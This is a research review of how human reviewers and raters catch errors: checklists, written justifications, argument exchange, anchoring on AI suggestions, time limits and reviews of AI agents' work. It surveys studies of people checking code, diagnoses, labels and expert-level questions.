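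Participants gave different reasons for missing the two flaws. Among those who heard nothing about security, the most common reason for missing the password in the log was that they had been concentrating on something else, such as the code's structure. For MD5, it was a lack of knowledge or experience. Once participants knew to look for security flaws, those who still missed the log flaw mostly said they had overlooked it, while those who missed MD5 mostly said they didn't know enough.

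Similarly, participants who spent longer were significantly more likely to find the password in the log, but not significantly more likely to find the use of MD5. They chose how long to spend, so this is only suggestive, but it makes sense. A reviewer has to follow the code to see that the password will end up in the log, so careful reading can help. The use of MD5 is easy to see, and a reviewer who knows that MD5 is insecure will notice the problem quickly, but more time may not help a reviewer who doesn't know this.

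Experiments on other kinds of checklists have had mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite one in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms as students who read without a set method. They also cite three studies that found no significant difference, though two of those involved software requirements rather than code. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* reports that checklists help with complex reviews but may make people worse at simple ones. This is plausible, because a reviewer who could have understood a short change in one reading has to spend part of the time answering the checklist's questions.

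### Slowing down and reflecting in diagnosis

Researchers can test doctors on written cases where the correct diagnosis is known. A common theory is that doctors make mistakes by settling too early on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. If so, making them slow down should help.

In *Diagnostic Errors*, researchers gave one group of trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery 15 minutes to diagnose a set of written cases and another group 30 minutes. The group with more time did slightly worse, but the difference in error rates wasn't significant (p = 0.74). However, that group used little of the extra time, averaging 68 seconds per case compared with 52 for the other group. The experiment therefore shows only that another 16 seconds per case made no detectable difference.

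Trainees who were further along in their training did make fewer errors. A written case contains all the evidence the trainee will get, so rereading it can at most reveal a symptom the trainee skipped. Slowing down could help more in a real clinic, where a doctor can use the time to ask another question or order a test.

Guided reflection gives the doctor something specific to do with the time, such as listing and comparing other possible diagnoses. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, randomly assigned 90 advanced medical students to four conditions and had them work through six patient cases on a computer. One group had to write down every diagnosis they considered while they gathered test results, and then rank them. Two other groups did the same using a list of 17 diagnoses that could explain the patient's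 main complaint. Like the security experiment, this design separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of the list. The lists reduced errors, but by varying amounts.

The trainees in *Diagnostic Errors* saw no significant benefit from a similar list (p = 0.56), although those without one made slightly more errors. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, covers four more studies of medical checklists. Two of them, both Canadian, found that checklists improved accuracy in cardiology. In one of these, experts used the list to verify a diagnosis, so it added some structure to a second look. In the third study, a checklist of symptoms did no better than usual care. The fourth, set in emergency medicine, concluded that checklists could prevent errors by suggesting diagnoses that doctors hadn't thought of.

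These medical results offer little evidence that telling people to slow down is enough. The evidence for checklists is more encouraging, but the studies differ so much in what the checklists contained and when doctors used them that an average effect wouldn't mean much.

### Errors on the list and errors off it

The most useful checklist items are about errors that people can easily recognize but don't think to check for. Dunsmore planted one such defect, a parameter (a piece of information passed to part of the program) that the code never used. The checklist included a question about whether the code used all its parameters. In the checklist group, 83% of students found this defect, compared with 26% of the systematic group and 22% of the use-case group. This defect accounts for half of the checklist group's lead over the systematic group. Without it, the two groups' averages would be 6.5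 and 5.9 defects instead of 7.3 and 6.2.

A checklist therefore improves overall accuracy only as far as its items match the errors that occur. If a checklist raises detection from 25% to 85% for a type of error that makes up a tenth of the total, overall detection rises by six percentage points. Dunsmore's checklist matched unusually well because it drew on defects from two earlier experiments, and 11 of the 14 new defects were similar to those. Dunsmore acknowledges this as a weakness of the experiment, but also sees the result as support for basing checklists on past errors. Someone writing a checklist for AI outputs could do the same with records of a model's earlier mistakes, but would need to update the list whenever a new model made different ones.

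Omissions are particularly hard to detect. Students in all three groups had trouble finding defects where necessary code was missing, and 12 of the 23 students with the checklist named this as a weakness of the method. Dunsmore points out that a question such as "Is all code present?" doesn't help the reader work out what should be there. It is better to compare the code with an independent description of what it should do. For an AI-written summary, that would mean listing the main points of the source before reading the summary.

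All 69 students missed one defect, whichever of the three methods they used, even with up to 90 minutes to read 200 lines. The defect involved a subtle misuse of a class library, which is a collection of ready-made code, and finding it required understanding how that library worked.

Reviewers can also miss an error that their checklist covers. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, 22 of the 41 people with the seven-item list missed the password in the log, even though the list had been cut down to questions relevant to the code and the software warned participants if they left any unanswered. A reviewer can glance at the code and choose the reassuring answer, and the record will look the same as if they had checked carefully. Requiring reviewers to quote the relevant line or give a reason for each answer would make this harder.

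People given a checklist may not follow it. Only five of the 23 students in Dunsmore's checklist group reported using the checklist exactly as instructed. Another five said they found defects first and then looked for a question that fitted, and one ignored the list and just read the code. Some of the apparent effect of a checklist is therefore the effect of ordinary reading.

An incomplete checklist could do more harm in diagnosis than in code review. If the correct diagnosis is missing from a list of 17, a doctor who works through the list may be less likely to consider that diagnosis and will have 17 plausible wrong answers to choose from.

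## Requiring raters to justify their labels

Requiring a reason for every label makes it harder for raters to tick boxes quickly. It may prompt them to look at the evidence again, or to be more careful because someone might check their reasons. Both effects would help even if nobody read the reasons. If people do read them, they can also discard poorly supported labels, or show the reasons to raters who disagree and let them reconsider.

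### Copying the supporting passage

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search, such as one for dogs to adopt. In one version of the task, workers only gave a rating. In another, they also had to justify it by copying two or three sentences from the page. In a third, workers reviewed one another's ratings. The researchers collected five ratings for each of 700 pages in each version, over 10,000 in total. The gold labels came from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search engines, and 54% of the pages were relevant.

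| Average for single raters | Rating only | Rating and copied passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, relevant or not | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy, three grades of relevance | 47% | 64% |
| Agreement between raters (kappa), relevant or not | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Seconds per page, experienced raters | 27 | 29 |

The researchers ignored the copied passages when they calculated these figures, so the improvement came entirely from asking for them.

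"Experienced" here means workers who completed at least 20 tasks. They were 8% of the workforce but did about half the rating. Beginners took longer in both versions, and they sped up more slowly when they had to copy a passage. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), an extended report on the same experiment, contrasts this with an earlier study in which annotators had to highlight several phrases in each movie review, and giving reasons doubled the time.

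Two seconds is barely enough to copy and paste a few sentences, so experienced raters can't have spent much longer reading. The requirement probably changed how they used their time, or discouraged guessing. When Kutlu and colleagues pooled five ratings per page, a statistical method that gives less weight to unreliable raters raised accuracy from 84% to 86% for plain ratings, but didn't improve on the 92% for ratings with passages. They take this as evidence that the requirement had already removed some of the poor work, which would fit with less guessing.

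Requiring justifications may have raised accuracy by driving away some workers. Both versions of the task paid five cents, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have avoided or abandoned the one that required justifications. They checked whether that version had attracted more experienced raters, using the 43% of the data they still had. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced raters and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones, so experience doesn't explain the gain. But careless workers may have been more likely to leave. A company that hires from an open marketplace would benefit either way, while one with a fixed team of conscientious raters might gain much less.

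The size of the gain is also uncertain because the published figures are hard to reconcile. If five raters are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 76% of the time. The reported figure was 84%, even though raters who agree as often as these did should benefit less from pooling than independent raters would. Single raters may therefore have been more accurate than 65%, which would make the true gain smaller than 15 percentage points.

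Copied passages are also better evidence that a page is relevant than that it is irrelevant, since no passage can show that the rest of the page contains nothing relevant. Workers who rejected a page sometimes pasted in an error message or wrote "N/A". With AI outputs, approvals are harder to support than rejections, because a rater can quote an error but not the absence of errors. Kutlu and colleagues considered requiring passages only for relevant pages, but worried that workers would call pages irrelevant to save effort. Similarly, if a company required quotations only for rejections, its raters would have an incentive to approve, which could increase false approvals.

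### Written explanations that added little

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, got a less encouraging result. They wanted multiple-choice questions about short texts that people could answer but that were difficult for language models, and they randomly assigned workers to different ways of writing them. One group also had to write one to three sentences explaining how to reach each correct answer and what made the question challenging.

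By that measure, the explanations didn't help. On questions where all the human checkers agreed, people outscored a language model by 7.0 percentage points in the ordinary group, 5.5 in the group that wrote explanations, and 13.9 in a group that received training and feedback from experts. However, the questions with explanations contained fewer giveaways. A model that saw the text and answer choices but not the question picked the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 70% for the ordinary questions.

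Nangia and colleagues read 100 of the explanations and found that about 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates. Nearly all of those were trivial, such as saying that the question required "good and deep knowledge". The others were usually much better and gave specific reasoning. The researchers leave open whether requiring explanations would work if they screened out people who wrote trivial ones.

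This conflicts with the web page experiment less than it seems to. Nangia and colleagues' workers were writing questions, not rating answers, and the researchers measured how difficult the questions were. A worker who has just written a question about a text knows where the answer is, and can explain it without looking at the evidence again. The workers also justified their work in written explanations, and a vague sentence can be reused for any question. The web page raters had to give a passage from the page, and software can check that the passage appears there.

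The conflict is more direct with a 2017 study by Chang and colleagues, which Kutlu and colleagues describe. Workers in that study labeled images, and asking them for written justifications didn't improve accuracy unless the researchers made further use of the justifications. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that free-form reasons are harder to check than copied passages. That is plausible, but none of these experiments compared the two forms on the same task.

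Some later preference datasets include written reasons. HelpSteer3-Preference includes annotators' reasons for their choices, and CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators mark the parts of an answer they liked or disliked and say why. Neither dataset has gold labels for these preferences, so neither shows whether giving reasons made the raters more accurate. The reasons may still be useful for training models.

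### Expecting to explain oneself

Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify a judgment. In a 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Kim, people read someone's answers to part of a personality test and predicted the rest. Those who were told before reading the answers that they would have to explain their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident than people who didn't have to explain anything. Telling people only after they had read the answers had neither benefit.

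*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of this research, concludes that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience believes. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy and cares about how people reached their judgments. People who know the audience's view tend to move toward it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend their position. Accountability can make some judgments worse, because people who expect to explain themselves may give weight to irrelevant details.

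This suggests telling raters about the requirement before they read the output, and not telling them which answer the company expects. If the text box appears only after a rater has chosen a label, the rater is more likely to use it to defend that label. A rater who expects a supervisor to compare each label with the majority's also has a reason to guess the majority's answer, which is a poor way to catch an error that most raters miss.

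An experiment in *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) provides weak evidence that raters are more accurate when they expect to explain their answers. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it implied that a particular person had lived in a particular place. Under the official rules, holding national office counts as having lived in that country, but merely working in a city doesn't count as having lived there. Workers who only gave answers were right 59% of the time. Another group had to justify each answer in writing, then read an opposing argument and reconsider. Their initial answers were right 66% of the time.

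Workers gave those initial answers before writing the justification for that sentence, so writing that justification can't have caused the improvement. They may have thought harder because they knew they would have to explain themselves, or learned from the arguments they had read about earlier sentences. Drapeau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that better workers were more likely to stay in the demanding version.

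### Filtering and reviewing

McDonnell and colleagues also used the passages they had collected to filter the ratings. They reasoned that accurate raters would tend to copy similar text, so their software compared the passages for each page and discarded ratings whose passages didn't closely match anyone else's. This raised the accuracy of five pooled ratings from 92% to 96%.

In the version with reviewers, one worker rated the page and copied a passage. Four others then saw the rating and the passage, gave their own verdicts and explained why they agreed or disagreed. Reviewing took experienced workers about 26 seconds. Multiplying their times by the number of ratings gives a rough cost for each design, though the accuracy figures also include less experienced workers:

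| Design | Worker time per page | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 plain rating | 27 seconds | 65% |
| 1 rating with passage | 29 seconds | 80% |
| 1 rating with passage, 1 review | 55 seconds | 85% |
| 5 plain ratings, majority vote | 135 seconds | 84% |
| 5 ratings with passages, majority vote | 145 seconds | 92% |
| 5 ratings with passages, filtered | 145 seconds | 96% |
| 1 rating with passage, 4 reviews | 133 seconds | 96% |

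A rating with a passage and one review was about as accurate as five plain ratings and took well under half the time. Reviews probably work well here because a passage about dogs for adoption makes a mistaken "not relevant" label easy to spot. They would help less if the passage looked convincing but the problem was elsewhere in the document.

The benefit of filtering is less certain. Kutlu and colleagues report that the same filtering methods reduced accuracy in a 2018 follow-up study, and they don't know why. Filtering also seems risky for subtle errors because it can discard the rating from the only person who noticed the problem, as can HelpSteer3-Preference's rule of keeping the ratings that agree most. It would be safer to send any unusual passage to a reviewer.

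### Raters who exchange arguments

In Drapeau and colleagues' study, workers' accuracy rose further, from 66% to 71%, after they read an opposing argument. That was 12 percentage points higher than the accuracy of workers who only gave answers. The arguments came from the most accurate participants in an earlier run.

Some workers judged these arguments poorly. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer after reading a bad argument as adopted one after reading a good argument. Accuracy rose from 63% to 78% after reconsideration among workers whose own justifications used more complex language than most. In another test, the researchers wrote some of the opposing arguments themselves. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading these, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the changes were no more likely to be toward the correct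 answer. Accuracy was higher with the researchers' arguments (80% against 71%), though the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.08).

Timing may also matter. When workers in early trials saw arguments for both sides before giving a first answer, they were no more likely to choose correctly. They had less information than a judge in a live debate, where the advocates can answer each other.

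MicroTalk, the researchers' full system, asked workers to justify or reconsider their labels only when needed. The median worker took 25 minutes to label 20 sentences (about 75 seconds each), compared with 15 minutes (45 seconds each) for plain ratings. On a budget of 40 cents per sentence, enough for eight plain ratings, MicroTalk reached 77% accuracy, while plain ratings reached 64%. With more money, MicroTalk rose to 84%, but plain ratings never passed 65%. Adding plain ratings stopped helping after the first three or four because the majority was wrong about many of the sentences, so the arguments seem to have raised accuracy beyond what more votes could achieve.

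That advantage depended on keeping only the workers who wrote complex justifications, and the budget didn't include the cost of finding them. A more serious problem is that all 20 sentences had the same correct answer, that the person had lived in the place. Anything that made workers more willing to say yes would have raised their measured accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether they got better at telling true claims from false ones.

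In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) paired workers who disagreed and had them discuss the question in a live chat. On 23 questions of the same kind, including the 20 from MicroTalk, discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for reading a single opposing argument, as in MicroTalk. Selecting workers by the complexity of their justifications didn't help this time, so Chen and colleagues trained people to recognize good arguments instead.

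The conversations were expensive:

| | One opposing argument | Live discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 14 seconds | 225 seconds |
| Average number per worker | 16.8 | 7.7 |
| Total time per worker | about 4 minutes | about 29 minutes |
| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 6.8 | 16.7 |
| Gain per minute (percentage points) | about 1.8 | about 0.6 |

Discussion took more than seven times as long as single arguments and produced about two and a half times the gain. The comparison slightly favors single arguments because it leaves out the time other workers spent writing them. Workers also spent much of the discussion time waiting for a partner to reply. Chen and colleagues estimate that discussion was still worth the money for anyone who needed the highest accuracy, because the accuracy of pooled answers levelled off about five points lower with single arguments, however many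 workers took part.

Most of these questions again had the same correct answer, but a second experiment avoided that problem. Twelve workers solved word puzzles with seven to ten options each, and discussion raised their accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. No comparison group got more time without discussion, so some workers might have found the answer alone with another two minutes per puzzle. The puzzles also suit discussion unusually well, because the correct answer is easy to recognize once someone explains it.

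Many disagreements between raters are harder to settle. Schaekermann et al. (2018) point out that earlier studies of argument exchange mostly assumed that every disagreement had a correct resolution. If two raters disagree because they value different things in an answer, a long discussion may only show who is more persistent. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) focuses on preserving such differences of opinion. It proposes an AI discussion partner, partly because live discussion between people takes much more time.

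In all these systems, raters argued for answers they had chosen themselves, and only when two of them disagreed. If every rater approves the same wrong output, nobody raises an objection. For example, all 69 of Dunsmore's students missed the same defect, so pairing them up wouldn't have started a discussion about it.

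## Checking an AI's suggestion: anchoring and the time allowed

People who check AI outputs usually see an answer before forming their own. That answer tends to pull their judgment toward it, which psychologists call anchoring. In Tversky and Kahneman's (1974) explanation, people start from the answer they are given and adjust away from it, but not far enough. Adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. If this explanation is right, people with more time should adjust further.

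Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring with a modified version of Bayes' rule. Suppose a rater is choosing between answers A and B, and an AI suggests B. The rater's odds in favor of A are

odds = E^α × S^β × P^γ

where E is how strongly the evidence on the screen favors A, S is how strongly the AI's suggestion does, and P is the rater's odds before seeing either. An unbiased rater has exponents of 1, while an anchored rater gives the suggestion too much weight, so β is above 1.

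Suppose the evidence favors A by 3 to 1 (E = 3), the AI is right 70% of the time and the rater has no initial preference. The AI suggests B, so S = 3/7. An unbiased rater's odds for A are 3 × 3/7, or about 1.3, so the rater correctly overrules the AI. For an anchored rater with β = 1.5, the odds fall to about 0.84 and the rater accepts B. If closer reading made the evidence clearer and raised E to 4, the odds would be about 1.1 and the anchored rater would choose A.

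### Ten seconds or twenty-five

Rastogi and colleagues tested this on 47 Mechanical Turk workers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as their absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases with feedback, the workers judged 36 more while seeing an AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in randomly ordered blocks, and couldn't move on early. In eight cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction.

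Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the 15 extra seconds is wide, from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points. Participants disagreed with only about 10% of the other predictions at every time limit, so the extra time didn't simply make them more suspicious of the AI.

It doesn't seem to have helped them catch the AI's own mistakes, though. The predictions on the screen were right in 21 of 36 cases (58.3%). The researchers had created eight of the 15 errors by reversing the AI's predictions, so seven of the 28 unaltered predictions were the AI's own errors. Participants disagreed with about a tenth of those 28, so they can't have caught more than about 40% of the AI's own errors, even if every disagreement was justified. This makes sense, because a reversed prediction contradicts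 the facts on the screen. When the AI makes its own mistake, the facts are often misleading, as with a student who has a good record but fails.

Some of what looks like anchoring may also have been reasonable trust. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match. In the example above, an unbiased rater who believed that figure would accept B.

### More time where the AI is unsure

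Checking every suggestion slowly takes a lot of time, so Rastogi and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time among cases. They assume that extra time raises accuracy where the AI is unsure but lowers it where the AI is confident, because people would start rejecting suggestions that are mostly correct. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to give confident predictions the minimum time and spend the rest on the others. For example, if half the cases are uncertain and the time allowed averages 17.5 seconds per case with a minimum of 10, each uncertain case gets 25 seconds.

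They tested this policy on 479 people, randomly assigned to five groups. This time the participants saw three useful facts that the AI didn't have, so they had a real chance of correcting it.

| Group | Average seconds per case where the AI was unsure | Accuracy where the AI was unsure and wrong | Accuracy on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Equal time for every case | 17.5 | 36.4% | 61.5% |
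| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 17.5 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| More time where the AI was unsure | 25 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Giving people an extra seven and a half seconds raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point in cases where the AI was wrong and unsure. Also showing them that the AI was unsure added another six points. No group saw the AI's confidence without getting the extra time, so showing the confidence might have worked just as well alone.

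Even the best group with AI predictions did far worse on these cases than people who had the same 25 seconds but saw no prediction. Those people weren't more accurate overall, however, because they also lost the benefit of the AI's correct predictions.

Participants who didn't know the reason for the policy agreed with 84% of the AI's confident predictions, compared with about 88% in the groups with equal or random times. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending longer only on the AI's weakest predictions made it look worse than it was. The policy also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, because raters get less time to check confident predictions.

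### Advice before or after the rater's own answer

Another remedy is to have raters commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Swaroop and colleagues compared this with showing the AI's answer first in their logic puzzles, in which people used a list of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of puzzles, an acceptable but inferior one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of inferior and wrong recommendations that people adopted.

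In the second experiment, some participants saw a countdown for the whole session and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle:

| | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no timer | 76 | 41% | 77% |
| Advice first, timer | 41 | 59% | 74% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 79 | 36% | 79% |
| Own answer first, timer | 55 | 44% | 76% |

Time pressure significantly increased overreliance on the AI when people saw its advice before answering. The increase was smaller when they gave their own answer first, though part of that advantage may come from the 14 extra seconds they took. Without a timer, the order made no significant difference to overreliance. In the first experiment, overreliance didn't rise significantly under time pressure, perhaps because people stayed in the habit of answering quickly after the timer disappeared.

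Accuracy barely changed because copying the AI was a sensible strategy for people in a hurry. The AI alone would have scored 70% (inferior medicines earned half credit), while people with a timer and no advice scored 51%. But average accuracy is a poor measure of how well people catch the AI's errors, because hurried raters can agree with a good AI more often and keep almost the same accuracy while missing many more of its mistakes.

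Answering first can create the opposite problem, because the rater's own answer may become the anchor. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people who had less time to reconsider after the advice arrived usually relied on it less. A rushed rater who has already answered may therefore ignore a correction that deserved attention.

The benefit may also depend on the rater. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how much they overrelied on the AI. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's suggestion raised accuracy from 55% to 70% among the heavier overreliers but did little for the others. This analysis was exploratory, but people who overrelied in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second, so a company could identify them early.

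### Misread digits and misunderstood rules

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task closer to commercial data labeling. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as emissions from purchased electricity in 2020, and participants marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control the errors. The gold labels came from experts.

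| Error in the suggestion | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misread figure, such as confused digits | 82% |
| Right figure for the wrong year or type of emissions | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The instructions said, for example, that a figure had to cover the whole company. These rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Participants could spot a misread figure by comparing two numbers, but to catch the third kind of error they had to realize that a rule applied and understand it. Misunderstanding also caused false alarms. To judge one correct suggestion, participants had to know the difference between two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity, and 79% rejected it.

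After sorting participants into quartiles by annotation time and adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants were more accurate. They made fewer false approvals but more false alarms. Simpler comparisons showed little link between time and accuracy. The correlation over the whole task was below 0.04, and participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not.

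Both results can be true. A few people who left a screen open while doing something else could hide a modest benefit in a simple correlation, but they would affect a comparison of quartiles less. The 55-second averages also mix tables that people understood with tables they didn't, and someone who misreads a rule may take as long to reach the wrong answer as someone else takes to reach the right one.

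However, slower people may have been more accurate partly because they were more suspicious of the AI. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions, so rejecting every suggestion would score 57% and accepting every one would score 43%. If slower people rejected both correct and wrong suggestions ten percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by about 1.4 points in this test. If the AI were mostly correct, the same habit would lower their accuracy. Suspicion may also partly explain the study's finding that people with less favorable attitudes to AI were more accurate, since they too made more false alarms.

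Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's as wrong. These participants rejected fewer suggestions than the others, which meant more false approvals and fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared in the adjusted analysis. This is direct evidence that raters approve more suggestions when only rejections require extra work.

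A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Neither did starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three correct ones. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the false approvals were due to anchoring.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, so a reviewer has much more to check than a single figure. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, published in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 said that a leading concern was subtle bugs that pass review.

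*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed.

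The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. The comparison is weak because each summary came with different tasks. Participants often said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable, but a process can look reasonable even if one of its steps contains a mistake.

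For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with a standard one, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
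| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors sooner, but they didn't find more of them. The small difference in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The display may have made accuracy rise faster with time without raising the maximum accuracy people could reach, although with 12 participants even the gain in speed is uncertain.

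The higher confidence in missed errors is a concern. The display put a green check mark next to each requirement that the agent's own record listed as met, even if the record was wrong. Participants could easily have taken these marks as independent confirmation.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent for six short Python tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but violated one of the requirements. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

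| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The largest loss was between the first two stages. In many tasks, people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. They fixed 65% of the defects when they checked for a risk specific to the task and 6% when they didn't. The researchers classified the checks afterward, so they may have been more likely to count a check as relevant if it had worked.

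Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the difference is the time it takes to repair code, so it doesn't show that another five minutes would have led to a fix in the failed tasks. The people who missed defects also didn't feel that they needed more time. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

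After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. In the second half, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, even though they did extra checking about as often (in 91% of tasks, versus 92% before). They became better at recognizing defects, and their checks seemed better aimed. Practice could explain some of this improvement, since everyone did these tasks last.

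### Checks that can reveal an error

A check is diagnostic if its result depends on whether the output is right. In one of the silent defects, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example gave the expected result despite the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

Bayes' rule shows how much a passed test should reassure a reviewer:

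odds of a defect after a pass = odds before × (chance that defective code passes ÷ chance that correct code passes)

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that some code is defective. If both correct and defective code always pass the supplied example, rerunning it ten times leaves the chance at 30%. A single pass on a better test, which correct code always passes and defective code passes only one time in five, lowers the chance to about 8%. The reviewer therefore learns more by spending a minute choosing the better test than by spending any amount of time rerunning the example.

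Working out an answer independently can also help a rater detect errors, because if it differs from the AI's answer, at least one of them is wrong. Doing this for a whole report or program would take too long, but before opening the output, a rater could calculate one important figure or decide which requirement the AI is most likely to have missed. This won't help if the rater makes the same mistake as the AI, as someone who misunderstands the emissions rules might.

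A reviewer can sometimes find an AI agent's error using only the agent's own record. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to read and classify the records of 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. A reviewer could have found this evidence by looking for contradictions instead of asking whether the steps seemed reasonable. In the other 28%, a reviewer would have needed a test or a source from outside the record.

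## Expert-level questions: what time cannot supply without knowledge

A rater can often look up information that the output doesn't contain, but may not know enough to understand it. Researchers have built two sets of very hard academic questions to test AI models, and also learned a good deal about the people who checked the questions.

### Half an hour with a search engine

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the multiple-choice questions in GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"). The researchers wanted questions that a web search wouldn't settle. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer them, and so did skilled people from other fields. These non-experts could search the web, had no tight deadline and earned large bonuses for right answers. They spent more than 35 minutes on each question on average, according to a post by one of GPQA's authors on NYU's website.

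The accuracy figures in the first row below come from *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the questions. The other rows are calculated from those figures, assuming that people either know an answer or guess.

| | Guessing | Skilled non-experts | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with four options | 25% | 34% | 65% |
| Answers known | 0% | 12% | 53% |
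| Implied accuracy with two options | 50% | 56% | 77% |

After more than half an hour of research, non-experts scored only nine percentage points above chance. As raters choosing between a right answer and a wrong one, they would also have done little better than chance.

Laziness is unlikely to explain the non-experts' low scores, given the bonuses and the time they took. Bad gold labels don't explain the scores either. GPQA estimates that up to 26% of the questions may be flawed, but even if non-experts matched the gold label on those only by chance, they got 37% of the sound questions right.

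This average is only one point on the time-accuracy curve. It suggests a very low ceiling, but without knowing how accurate the non-experts were after five minutes, we can't tell whether their accuracy had levelled off or was still rising slowly. The difference hardly matters in practice, because even if they kept gaining nine points every 35 minutes, they would need more than two and a half hours per question to match the experts.

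The experts made some mistakes that more time might have prevented. When an expert's answer differed from the question writer's, the expert admitted or described a mistake in 25% of cases. Counting those cases as agreement raises the experts' score from 65% to 74%. The remaining 26% of answers could reflect flawed questions or gaps in the experts' knowledge.

GPQA probably understates how much extra time helps an ordinary rater, because its questions were meant to be hard to answer with a web search. Many errors in AI outputs, such as a wrong date, are easy to look up.

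Checking a worked answer is also different from answering a question, because a non-expert can check some of the steps by redoing the arithmetic or looking up a source. But a fluent explanation may persuade someone who would otherwise have admitted they didn't know.

Even experts can answer a question without checking it properly. One GPQA physics question misused a technical term and contained a wrong formula. The first expert to try it made a careless mistake, then accepted the official answer and praised the question. The second pointed out the misused term. After the questions came out, another physicist told GPQA's author that readers could still tell which option was right. GPQA is therefore good evidence that non-experts can't find the answers to such questions in half an hour, but weaker evidence about how many errors they would find in someone else's solution.

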